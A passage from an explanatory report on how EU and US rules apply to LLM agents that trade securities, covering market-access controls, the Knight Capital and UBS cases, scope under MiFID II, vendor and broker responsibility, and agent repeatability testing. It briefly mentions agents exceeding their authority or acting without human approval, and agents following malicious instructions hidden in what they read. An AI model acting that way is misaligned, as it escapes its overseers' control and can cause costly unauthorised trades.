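In 2010, the SEC estimated that an average broker-dealer would spend about 60 hours a year on continuing legal and compliance work under the rule, including five hours of the chief executive's time but excluding technical maintenance. Nobody can personally examine a large firm's order systems in five hours, so the chief executive relies on reports from staff, and the certificate's accuracy depends on those reports. In its 2026 report, FINRA found that some firms had no inventory of the systems, controls and limits they had reviewed.

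The certificate does not mention individual algorithms. A chief executive could sign it truthfully without knowing that an LLM agent sends some of the firm's orders, as long as the controls would catch the agent's mistakes.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital shows what can happen when the controls are missing and the certificate is wrong. In 2012, this broker-dealer handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of trading. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

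Knight's order router, SMARS, received parent orders and split them into child orders for the exchanges. It contained a function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had a counter that stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no field in the order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

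When the programme started on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short.

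Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the open, the unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, which Knight had not connected to anything that could stop an order. Knight's main risk screen showed positions without showing the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

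Knight's compliance work had missed these problems. Staff had listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that the firm complied, without asking what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Eight senior employees signed statements supporting the chief executive's certification. His certificate said that Knight had "processes" to comply, when it should have said that the controls did comply. The SEC called this an unintentional drafting error but still treated it as a violation.

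Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013). Its trading loss was far larger and gave other firms a much stronger reason to improve their controls than the penalty did.

The case also extended the rule's practical reach to software releases. The rule's specific list of controls does not mention them, but the SEC found that Knight had broken the general duty to manage the risks of market access partly because it lacked controls over the deployment of new code. The SEC could therefore ask a US broker-dealer that runs its own LLM agent how it deploys changes to the agent's prompts and tools.

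Knight's software made no judgements, and the faulty server followed its code exactly. A limit on total purchases would have contained the damage even if nobody understood the cause. Such a limit needs to count orders that have been sent but not yet filled, which Knight's position limits did not do. If the fictional firm made the same mistake, its agent could hold 35,000 shares, send two more orders for 5,000 before either filled, and finish with 45,000 shares despite a limit of 40,000.

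### A $0.04 warrant at $4,500

In a more recent case, a control did stop an order, but a person then released it. Cboe's *Letter of Consent*, a settlement between the exchange operator and UBS Securities, describes the order, which UBS received on the afternoon of 7 March 2025. A customer wanted to buy 100,000 warrants, which are rights to buy shares later, at whatever price the market offered. Sellers were asking about $0.04 each, so the customer could expect to pay roughly $4,100.

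The order was large compared with the warrant's usual trading volume, and UBS's system paused it with a soft block, a warning that staff can override. Staff released it. They could have set a maximum price by hand, but UBS did not require them to. The system then split the order and priced each child order from the latest market quote. UBS's order prices rose with the quotes, and warrants traded above $4,500 each, more than the customer could have expected to pay for all 100,000.

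No later control stopped the child orders, because UBS had designed its system to exempt any order that staff had released from a soft block. A separate price restriction did not apply to warrants. The exchanges cancelled all the trades at $0.04 or more. UBS accepted a censure and a $15,000 fine, plus another $15,000 in a related matter, without admitting or denying the violations. Cboe dates the settlement to 5 August 2026.

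UBS's mistake would be easy to repeat with an LLM agent. A firm might rely on a person to approve every unusual order, but that person may release an order because it looks plausible and comes with a well-written rationale. Human approval is safer if the hard limits on price and quantity still apply afterwards.

A second settlement from 2026 raises doubts about how much a regulator can rely on a firm's promises. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports faulty controls at TD Securities and its predecessor, Cowen, between November 2021 and April 2026. One control compared an order with the share's average daily volume, but the firm had set the limit at 500 percent of that average, according to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*. In 2023, Cowen told four regulatory bodies that it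 had fixed or was fixing such problems, but it had not done so. The fines totaled $225,000.

### FINRA's rules for supervision and developers

The Market Access Rule contains little about how a firm should build an algorithm. FINRA covers more of this through its supervision rule, Rule 3110, which it applies to algorithmic trading strategies. Rule 3110 requires each member firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that suits its business.

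FINRA's Regulatory Notice 15-09, from March 2015, recommends practices in five areas: general risk assessment, code development, software testing, trading systems and compliance. Among other things, firms should review their trading activity as a whole and consider forming a committee drawn from several disciplines. The notice is guidance, and FINRA acknowledges that a reasonable programme "may not foresee every potential failure". A firm that ignored the notice would still have to show that its supervision was reasonable, which could be difficult if it had put an untested agent into live trading.

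FINRA also requires some staff who work on trading algorithms to register. The rule, announced in FINRA's *SEC Approves Rule to Require Registration of Associated Persons* (Regulatory Notice 16-21), took effect on 30 January 2017. It applies to staff who are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy, and to those who supervise or direct that work day to day. They must pass the Series 57 examination and register as Securities Traders (National Law Review, *FINRA Releases Notice Regarding the SEC’s Approval of Algorithmic Trading Developer Registration*, 2016).

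FINRA is stricter on this point than RTS 6, which requires suitable skills but no particular examination. With an LLM agent, it may be unclear who designed the strategy. If a portfolio manager at a US firm writes the instructions that determine when the agent buys, that manager has probably designed the strategy and should register, even without writing any code. The vendor's engineers would not normally have to register, because they do not work for the member firm. The Series 57 tests knowledge of securities trading and its rules, so passing it is not evidence that someone can evaluate a language model.

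### Futures and the withdrawn Regulation AT

If the agent bought a futures contract on a share index to hedge its purchases, the Market Access Rule would not cover that order, because a different agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), regulates futures. The CFTC once proposed rules much closer to the European ones.

The CFTC published that proposal, Regulation AT, in 2015. It would have required trading firms to develop, test and monitor their algorithms according to prescribed standards, and some firms that traded with their own money would have had to register for the first time. Firms, their brokers and the exchanges would each have applied pre-trade controls. The most disputed part would have made firms keep their source code in a repository that the CFTC could inspect without a subpoena. After strong objections from the industry, the CFTC narrowed the proposal in 2016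 and withdrew it in 2020.

In December 2020, the CFTC adopted three electronic trading risk principles for exchanges. An exchange must set rules for its participants to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, subject all electronic orders to its own pre-trade controls, and promptly notify the CFTC of significant disruptions. Brokers that clear futures trades have a separate duty to screen customers' orders against risk limits. The principles do not require trading firms to test or certify their algorithms, though an exchange may require it.

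The CFTC could have learned a good deal about a clock-based algorithm by inspecting its source code. For an agent running on a vendor-hosted model, inspectors would have found the code that collects the news and sends the orders, and perhaps the prompt, but nothing that let them predict what the agent would buy. The CFTC also dropped the testing standards in Regulation AT, which would have been more useful.

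### What US regulators say about agents

FINRA has not written separate rules for agents. *GenAI*, part of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, describes the existing rules as technologically neutral, so the same duties apply to generative AI as to any other tool. It lists ways agents could cause harm, including acting without human approval, exceeding their authority and taking so many steps that nobody can trace the outcome.

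FINRA suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version they used and when, restricting what an agent can do, and deciding where a person must review its actions. It found that its members most commonly used generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them, so its advice probably does not draw on much experience with agents that trade.

In January 2026, Ruppert observed that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may also lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision assumes. A new human trader would probably ask a colleague before buying on a story that looked odd, even if no written rule required it. A firm has to put that habit into the agent's instructions or controls. Ruppert's observations are a reason for caution, but they create no new requirements.

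Banks also have guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from decisions based on a model's output. From 2011, the main document was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

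Much of SR 26-2 would suit an LLM agent. It recommends that banks validate a model before its first use, and that they limit its use or watch it more closely if they urgently need to use it sooner. It calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts independent of the developers and influential enough to get the model changed. Banks that buy a model should understand its design and performance and keep monitoring it, even if the vendor withholds the code.

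A footnote, however, excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It says that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any system outside the guidance. Banks therefore have to control their agents but have no agreed text on how. A conventional statistical model that supplies the agent with a price forecast remains in scope, so a bank could have clearer guidance for the forecast than for the agent that acts on it.

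The exclusion matters less because SR 26-2 is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act if poor model management breaks a law or leads to unsafe practices. A bank can also voluntarily apply the guidance's principles to an agent. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the agencies have committed to issuing a request for information on AI models. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

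### US and European duties compared

| Subject | EU and UK | US securities markets |
|---|---|---|
| Main object of the rules | The firm's trading algorithms and systems | The broker-dealer's access to the market |
| Testing before launch | RTS 6 requires it | FINRA recommends it; the SEC expects controls over code deployment |
| Approval of an algorithm | A person designated by senior management | No specific sign-off in the Market Access Rule |
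| Certificate | The firm certifies to the venue that it tested the algorithm against disorderly trading | The chief executive certifies each year that the access controls comply |
| Pre-trade controls | Required | Required, under the broker-dealer's direct and exclusive control |
| Annual review | Self-assessment and validation report on all algorithmic trading | Documented review of the market access business |
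| Developers | Must have suitable skills | Those primarily responsible must pass an examination and register |
| Notice to supervisors | Required when a firm trades by algorithm | None in the Market Access Rule |

The American approach has two considerable advantages when the trader is an LLM agent. First, it does not require anyone to predict what the algorithm will do. A broker-dealer can test a limit of 5,000 shares by sending an order for 5,001, and the result remains valid after the vendor changes the model. Second, responsibility is clear, because the broker-dealer answers for every order under its identifier.

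European firms have pre-trade controls too, so the disagreement is over whether testing and approving each algorithm adds enough to justify the work. An American sceptic could point out that the Nordic flash crash of 2022 happened more than four years after RTS 6 took effect, and that the supervisors' later exercise still found weak controls at some firms. A firm can also document an agent extensively without understanding it well.

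The argument for the European approach depends on errors that order limits cannot catch. If the fictional firm's agent relies on a story that the news agency has withdrawn and buys 40,000 shares at the market price in eight orders of 5,000, every order may pass a US broker-dealer's controls because the price and quantity are normal and the customer has enough credit. A European firm must decide beforehand how the agent should behave and test whether it does, so it has a chance to find the problem before spending €800,000.

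For an LLM agent, that chance seems worth the extra work, provided the firm tests the whole agent and not just the code around the model. FINRA could treat a US member firm's failure to test this way as poor supervision under Rule 3110, but it would probably learn of the failure only after the agent had traded.

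## Deciding whether an agent is covered and who is responsible

The European duties to test, approve and certify an agent apply only if the firm uses it for algorithmic trading. MiFID II defines this as trading in which a computer algorithm "automatically determines individual parameters of orders", with limited or no human intervention. ESMA's *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2022), an answer to a question about order-management tools, quotes the definition's examples of these parameters: whether to initiate the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission.

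The definition covers a system that determines even one parameter of an order, but leaves out systems that only choose the venue, pass on orders without changing them, confirm them, or process completed trades. A firm can therefore ask whether a computer determines anything about an order beyond where to send it. The clock-based algorithm meets this test because it decides the size and timing of each child order.

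A firm could find some support in the rules for arguing that an LLM is not an algorithm in this sense. *Algorithmic trading*, a reference page on carbon-market rules, covers Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017), which supplements MiFID II. The article refers to systems that make decisions "according to pre-determined parameters", and nobody determines in advance how an LLM will interpret a headline. But the firm does set the agent's instructions, its tools and the most it may buy. A recital in the same regulation also describes algorithmic trading more broadly, as including any arrangement where the system makes decisions at any stage of trading other than the choice of venue.

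ESMA defines an algorithm as a set of computer instructions that determines at least one parameter of an order by itself, and it must be possible to test and control the algorithm. If a firm claimed that its agent was too unpredictable to count as an algorithm, its supervisor would have a good reason to stop the agent.

### Four versions of the agent

The fictional firm could build its agent in four ways, and the law treats them differently.

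In the most limited version, the agent only writes research notes. It reads about the new contract and estimates its value, and a portfolio manager decides whether to buy. According to ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2017), an algorithm that only informs a trader of an opportunity does not count as algorithmic trading, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either. But the manager would normally hand the purchase to the clock-based algorithm, so the firm would be trading by algorithm and would have to apply RTS 6 to the execution. The agent is probably not covered if the manager really chooses which share to buy, when, at what price and in what quantity, although ESMA's wording allows a stricter reading. But if the note ends with "buy 5,000 at €20.00 or less before noon" and the manager does exactly that, the agent has proposed an order.

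In the next version, the agent fills in an order and a trader approves it. ESMA considers this agent in scope because a computer still determined the order's parameters, and the exclusion applies only when a person determines all of them. On this view, the agent stays in scope even if the trader lowers the order's price from €20.00 to €19.95, because the trader has still accepted the agent's quantity and timing.

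The firm could counter that the definition requires "limited or no human intervention", and that a trader who rejects half of the proposals and reprices the others intervenes a good deal. ESMA's reading gives those words little effect. But the firm would have to prove how carefully its traders review proposals, and the UBS warrant order showed how little review a human release can involve. Macfarlanes, a law firm, warns in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* that ESMA's interpretation could catch even basic automated order processing that needs human authorisation. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises firms to treat the briefing as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. The fictional firm would do better to use human approval as an extra control than to rely on it for an exemption.

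An agent that sends its orders automatically is clearly covered, because it decides whether to buy, when, at what price and how many shares.

Finally, the agent might pass an instruction such as "buy 40,000 shares today at no more than €20.00" to a separate execution algorithm. The execution algorithm is in scope because it splits the order. The agent is also in scope because it decided to initiate the purchase and set the total quantity and maximum price.

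Using a broker's execution algorithm does not appear to take the fictional firm outside the rules. In 2016, ESMA stated that a firm does not trade by algorithm if it merely transmits a client's order to another firm that does, but the fictional firm's own agent produced the order. Even without an agent, the firm might be covered, because in a 2022 answer ESMA treated firms that trade through automated order-management functions, such as order slicing, as engaged in algorithmic trading themselves.

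| Version | What the agent determines | Is the agent in scope? | Do the sign-off and test duties in Article 5 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research notes only | Nothing, if a person sets every parameter | Probably not | No, if the agent is out of scope |
| Proposed orders that a trader approves | Usually timing, price and quantity | Yes, in ESMA's view | Yes, unless people also execute the orders by hand |
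| Orders sent automatically | Whether to buy, timing, price and quantity | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions to an execution algorithm | Whether to buy, total quantity and maximum price | Yes | Yes, on the better reading |

### Can an agent that only generates signals avoid testing?

Article 5(6) of RTS 6 applies several duties only to trading algorithms "leading to order execution": sign-off by a designated person, the required content of the test method, the four standards that the algorithm must meet, and the duty to adapt tests to each market. A firm whose agent only generates signals might conclude that it can skip all of them because its agent leads to a decision, while a different program leads to execution.

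The recital behind this exclusion makes the argument hard to defend. The European Commission exempts a pure decision algorithm only if people execute its orders by non-automated means, and an agent that sends its signals to an execution algorithm does not meet that condition. A recital cannot override an article but can help interpret it, and "leading to" is broad enough to cover a signal that another program turns into an order without human intervention.

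The exclusion can help firms in the version with human approval. Suppose the agent proposes 5,000 shares at €20.00 and the trader types the order into the venue's screen. On ESMA's reading, this is algorithmic trading because a computer chose the price and quantity. But a person executes the order by non-automated means, so the firm can plausibly claim the exclusion from the sign-off and test duties. The claim is much weaker if the trader clicks "approve" and software sends the order. RTS 6 does not define "non-automated means", but a single click followed by automatic transmission does not fit the phrase well.

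This difference makes sense if the only concern is market disorder, which is how the recital justifies it. Someone typing orders cannot send thousands of them in a minute. The difference makes less sense as a way to catch an LLM's bad decisions. The agent can misread a withdrawn news story just as easily when a trader retypes its order, and the trader may not check the story.

Under Article 5, a firm that qualifies for the exclusion must still establish a method for developing and testing its algorithms before deployment, and it must record material changes to its software. The exclusion removes only the requirements for what that method must contain. Article 5(6) does not mention the conformance test, the launch limits or the annual self-assessment, which other articles require.

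ESMA's own reading is harder to defend in borderline cases. Its list of activities that can count as determining an order's parameters includes machine-learning strategies that take no direct part in execution but "influence" algorithmic trading decisions. MiFID II uses the stronger word "determines". If an agent rates each news item from 1 to 10 and a conventional pricing model combines the rating with nineteen other inputs, the rating influences an order's price, but no one would ordinarily say that it determines the price. A firm could reasonably argue that such an agent is not itself a trading algorithm.

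A firm would gain little by successfully arguing that an agent feeding its pricing model is not covered, because it would still end up testing the agent as part of that model. The pricing model is certainly in scope, and the firm has to ensure that it does not behave in an unintended manner. If a strange headline can move one of the model's inputs from 2 to 9, the firm needs to test what happens to the orders.

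### The firm, the vendor and the broker

When an agent covered by the rules places a bad order, several companies may have contributed to it. ESMA's starting point is that an investment firm using someone else's algorithm is "fully and solely responsible" for complying with MiFID II and RTS 6. If only one of the companies is an investment firm under MiFID II, that company is responsible. ESMA's example is an algorithm from a provider outside the EU that is not authorised there as an investment firm, a description that would fit many model vendors.

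This allocation is fairer for an LLM agent than it may look, because the vendor supplied a general-purpose model and the firm gave it instructions, a news feed and a tool that places orders. If the agent buys 40,000 shares because of a false news story, the vendor probably did not know the model was trading. The firm may have a contractual claim against the vendor if the service failed, but the supervisor would still hold the firm responsible.

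A broker that executes the agent's orders also has duties. When one firm's algorithm initiates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA regards the executing firm as engaged in algorithmic trading and responsible for complying with RTS 6. If both firms trade by algorithm, both remain subject to the rules. ESMA wants their contract to allocate practical work such as testing, monitoring and record-keeping, but the contract cannot transfer legal responsibility. A broker should therefore want to know that an LLM produces the orders, since the broker may have to explain them to its supervisor.

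The broker has heavier duties if it provides direct electronic access, which lets a client send orders to the venue under the broker's trading code. Article 17 of MiFID II prohibits such access without effective controls and makes the broker responsible for ensuring that its clients comply with the directive and the venue's rules. If the client is also an authorised investment firm, as the fictional firm is, both are responsible. ESMA holds the broker solely responsible when the client is not subject to MiFID II.

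RTS 6 sets out what the provider has to do:

- It assesses a prospective client's strategies, systems, controls, trading history and ability to pay.
- It runs every order through its own pre-trade controls, and only the provider may change their limits.
- It monitors the client's trading in real time and must be able to stop the client's orders.
- It reassesses the client's systems and controls each year, taking account of changes in the nature or complexity of the trading.

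A US broker-dealer is in a similar position under the Market Access Rule, but the European provider must also look at how its client trades. If the fictional firm replaced its clock-based algorithm with an LLM agent in March and the provider's next reassessment was due in December, the provider could rely on an outdated description for nine months. A sensible access agreement would require the client to report such a change before making it.

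An arrangement counts as direct electronic access only if the client can choose the exact fraction of a second at which it enters an order and how long the order lasts within that time frame. ESMA clarified in 2017 that this refers to when the client sends the order, not when the order reaches the venue's matching software. Using an LLM that may take several seconds to reply does not seem to take a firm outside the definition, because the firm's ordinary code can still hold the finished order and release it at a chosen instant. If the firm instead gives a parent order to an algorithm on the broker's own systems, the broker's software controls the timing, so the arrangement normally falls outside the definition and the broker is responsible as an executing firm.

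### What a firm can get from a model vendor

ESMA expects outsourcing contracts to give the firm continuing access to information about how the algorithm works and performs, including data, test documents and records. The firm should also be able to monitor, suspend or terminate the trading without the provider's consent. Where a firm lacks direct control over a third party's trading system, ESMA accepts that the firm can meet some technical requirements by having the provider promise in a contract that the system complies. The firm remains ultimately responsible if that promise is false.

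This approach suits a company that sells execution algorithms to investment firms, because the company knows RTS 6 and can make a meaningful promise about its product. A general model vendor has little reason to promise that its model complies with European trading rules, because most of its customers do not trade shares.

The fictional firm can still satisfy part of the list without the vendor's help. It can suspend trading at any time by disabling the tool that places orders, because that tool runs on the firm's own systems. It can also save every context it sends and every reply it receives, test the complete agent, and set its own order limits. ESMA expects firms to take an active part in calibrating these limits even when they outsource the trading.

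The firm has to negotiate for the rest. The most useful terms would probably be a fixed model version, notice before the vendor changes or withdraws it, prompt reports of faults, and permission to show the vendor's documents to a supervisor. A large bank may get all of these, but a smaller firm may have to accept standard terms, and its request to inspect the model's weights or training data would probably fail. Another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, strengthens financial firms' position somewhat by setting minimum terms for their contracts with technology suppliers.

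The firm then has to decide whether the information it obtained amounts to the "sufficient knowledge" that Article 4 of RTS 6 requires. Neither RTS 6 nor ESMA explicitly requires a firm to be able to inspect a model's weights, and the firm would not learn much about the next order by doing so. Good test results and reliable warning of changes to the model are more useful. If the vendor will not give that warning, the case for using its model to place orders is weak, however good the model is, though the firm could still use it for research notes.

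### Customers who bring their own agents

Allocating responsibility works least well when the agent belongs to a retail customer. Robinhood's customers can connect an outside agent to a separate "agentic" account, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026). The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI agents work with other companies' software. A separate account can limit the loss to the money the customer puts into it, but it does not improve the agent's choices.

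According to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, brokers introduced these services within a few months of each other in 2026. Public began rolling out its Agents on 31 March. Robinhood opened agentic trading in shares on 27 May, soon added options, and confirmed on 1 July that crypto would follow. Coinbase introduced a crypto service on 11 June, and SoFi launched Composer later that month. Robinhood classifies connected agents as third-party tools and states that it does not control, supervise or audit them.

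That disclaimer troubled seven Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives, who wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, on 23 June 2026. They asked 13 questions, including whether a broker-dealer's obligations change when a customer uses an outside agent, when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser, and what liability the developer bears. They also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions or order size, and whether it had assessed the risk that agents act on false information or on malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

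Existing law settles part of the first question. The Market Access Rule requires a broker-dealer to control the orders it sends to an exchange, whether or not it supervises the program that wrote them, and Robinhood's disclaimer cannot remove that duty. Responsibility for the quality of the investment decision is harder to assign. US broker-dealers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a trade, but if the customer's own agent picks the share, the broker can argue that it recommended nothing. The developer may argue that it supplied only a general tool. The customer could then lose money on an unsuitable trade that no regulated company had a duty to prevent.

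The lawmakers asked for a reply by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reported on 13 August that it had found no public response. The source is a personal blog, and the SEC could have replied privately, so this is only modest evidence of inaction. In April, SEC staff had issued a statement on when certain interfaces for preparing transactions in crypto asset securities require broker-dealer registration. It does not settle who is responsible for an agent that buys ordinary shares. SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association, raised concerns about the statement's substance and the process behind it.

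European law leaves a similar gap. Scalable Capital's customers in Germany can trade through Claude and ChatGPT, but a private customer is not an investment firm and so does not have to test an agent under RTS 6. The broker usually does not have to ensure that the customer complies either, because the 2017 regulation that supplements MiFID II does not treat online brokerage as direct electronic access if clients cannot control the exact fraction of a second at which their orders enter the market.

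ESMA's view of executing firms may not close the gap. A retail broker does execute orders that someone else's algorithm initiated, but ESMA's example involves two firms and calls the party operating the algorithm a "market participant". Applying ESMA's view to every customer with a chatbot would make retail brokers responsible for a vast number of agents they have never seen. ESMA should clarify whether it intends that result. Retail brokers already have some duties, because ESMA expects even firms that do no algorithmic trading to have controls against erroneous orders, such as limits on price and order value and checks that the customer has enough cash.

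### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds relatively little to these duties. It applies to systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This clearly includes an LLM trading agent, but almost certainly not the clock-based algorithm, which follows a timetable that a programmer wrote.

The Act's strictest requirements, including an assessment before a system reaches the market, apply to high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on a list of uses, and algorithmic trading is not on it. The financial uses listed, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness or pricing life and health insurance, involve decisions that can exclude individuals from important services. An agent that buys €800,000 of shares for a firm may lose a lot of money, but it makes no such decision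 about individuals.

ESMA described the exclusion as current in February 2026 and noted that the high-risk list is subject to annual review, so a firm should check the list when it prepares its self-assessment. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 sought to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, but a delay would not affect an agent outside that category.

Article 50 of the Act still imposes transparency duties for AI systems intended to interact directly with people. These could apply to an agent that a broker offers to retail customers, who may need to be told that they are dealing with AI. They are unlikely to affect the fictional firm's agent, which exchanges messages with the firm's own code. The Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires vendors of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them. The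 fictional firm can ask for this documentation and use it as evidence under Article 4 of RTS 6, though it will not describe how the model behaves with the firm's own prompt and news feed.

ESMA wants firms to integrate any AI Act requirements into the governance arrangement they already need under Article 1 of RTS 6. For the fictional firm, this could be a short entry in the go-live file that records why the agent is not high-risk, who checked the current list and when they will check it again.

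## Defining the certified version and deciding when to retest

The head of risk's authorisation and the test results behind it cover one configuration of the agent. If the agent bought on a withdrawn news story in two of 1,000 tests, that rate applies to the model, prompt, notes and tools that the firm tested. After someone adds a sentence to the prompt, the old tests cannot show whether the rate is the same or much worse. A version number is usually enough to identify the clock-based algorithm that was tested, but the agent needs a longer description, and part of the agent is on the vendor's servers.

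### The configuration inventory

The firm can freeze some parts of the configuration. Others change as the agent works, so the firm has to log them for every model call.

| Component | What to freeze | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A dated version, if the vendor offers one | The version requested and the version named in the vendor's reply |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | The exact text | Which approved text each call used |
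| Code that builds the context | How it selects, orders and displays the inputs | The complete context |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, maximum reply length and, where available, the seed that starts the random draws | The settings in the request as sent |
| Memory | The starting notes and the rules for adding, searching and deleting notes | Each new note, when the agent wrote it, and which later calls included it |
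| Tools | The list of tools, their descriptions and their code | Each request and its result |
| Retrieval sources | The approved news feeds and databases | Each item, its source and its arrival time |
| Risk parameters | 5,000 shares and €100,000 per order; 40,000 shares and €800,000 in total | Every change and every blocked order |

Rewording a tool description can change what the agent does, because the model reads the description when it chooses a tool. A programmer may overlook such a change by treating the description as documentation. Ren and colleagues include the model version, prompt and parameters among the records a reviewer needs to explain why a rerun gave a different result.

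### How often a frozen agent repeats itself

Even if the firm freezes everything it can, the agent may decide the same case differently from one run to the next. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) measured this for seven models in the experiment of over 4,700 runs mentioned earlier. The agents handled suspicious transactions, checked proposed trades against portfolio limits and dealt with errors in financial data. Each task had 50 cases, and the agents ran most of them three to eight times. A case counted as repeatable only if every run ended in the same decision. The table shows the range across tasks for the six models that used tools.

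| Model | Repeatable cases | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 94–100% | 20–42% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion parameters | 62–86% | 34–43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68–96% | 35–63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (two tasks) | 50–68% | 40–57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82–86% | 14–67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64–78% | 24–69% |

Qwen was consistent largely because it kept choosing the same option, answering "investigate" for 76 percent of the suspicious transactions and "modify" for 82 percent of the trades. GPT-OSS does not fit Khatchadourian's general description of small models as almost perfectly repeatable. Across all the models, he detected no correlation between repeatability and accuracy, although 21 combinations of model and task are too few to rule out a moderate one.

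A follow-up, Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* (2026), reanalyses what appear to be largely the same runs and reveals two problems. The requests to the Claude models omitted the temperature setting, although the logs recorded it as zero. The software could also replace an unreadable reply with a default decision without recording the substitution, so some of the agreement may be artificial. A trading firm could make the same mistakes, which is why the inventory includes the settings actually sent.

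In July 2026, the follow-up also ran 100 cases three times each on two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. On average, 95.1 percent of GPT-5.6 Terra's runs and 94.2 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's matched the model's most common decision for the case. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because a case with two matching decisions out of three still scores 67 percent. An average of 95.1 percent therefore means that up to 15 percent of cases did not get the same decision in all three runs.

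The steps behind the decisions varied much more. Only 51.5 percent of Terra's runs and 45.0 percent of Sonnet's matched the most common sequence of tool requests and results. In one case, Sonnet called the same four tools in the same sequence in all three runs but worded a search differently. The search found no history in one run and a record of 50 earlier cases in the other two. The fictional firm's agent could also place the same order three times after reading different evidence, and a test that checked only the orders would miss this.

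A firm can estimate the error rate of an agent whose outputs vary by running it many times, and the testing articles of RTS 6 do not require an algorithm to give the same output each time. Khatchadourian argues that firms should establish repeatability before they trust accuracy figures, because an examiner may ask them to reproduce a past decision, but this is too strict as a rule for testing. Low repeatability does make testing more expensive, because each case needs more runs.

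### Why fixed settings leave some variation

Sampling is the easiest source of variation to remove. At a temperature of zero, the server always picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing at random. At higher temperatures, a fixed seed can make the random draws repeatable, but support varies by vendor. When Khatchadourian ran his tests, Anthropic's service did not accept a seed, and Google's accepted one but did not guarantee the same result.

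The scores themselves can also change slightly. Computers round sums, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A vendor's server usually processes several customers' requests together, and the batch size can change the order of addition. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the same prompt can therefore produce different text when run alone than when run in a batch, even at a temperature of zero.

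Such small differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. Rounding is very unlikely to change the choice if "buy" leads by 0.6, as in the earlier example, but if the lead is tiny, another customer's request could change the agent's choice from buying to waiting. The chosen token becomes part of the context for the next one, so the rest of the reply may differ too. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested OpenAI's service with fixed seeds over thousands of replies and found that differences were rare and occurred mostly at a few token positions.

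Engineers can remove this source of variation by using calculations that give the same result for any batch size. Some of the software that runs models has begun to include them, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). But they are slow. In an example from *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes a different solution, a single request that needed a repeatable answer reduced the speed of a batch of eleven requests by 56 percent. A vendor therefore has little reason to use these calculations for one trading firm if they slow down its other customers.

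The remaining variation comes from outside the model. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out that fixing the random seed does not stop a database or web page from changing. To repeat a decision under the same conditions, the firm has to restore the agent's notes and give it recorded tool results instead of live ones.

The fictional firm could gain more control by running a model on its own hardware. In *DFAH-Bench*, two small local models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, made identical decisions and tool requests across all eight runs in 99 of 100 groups. The other group was excluded because of formatting errors. However, every case required the same four tool calls, which left the models little room to vary. The firm would also have to pay for the hardware and might have to accept a less capable model.

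### When a change is material

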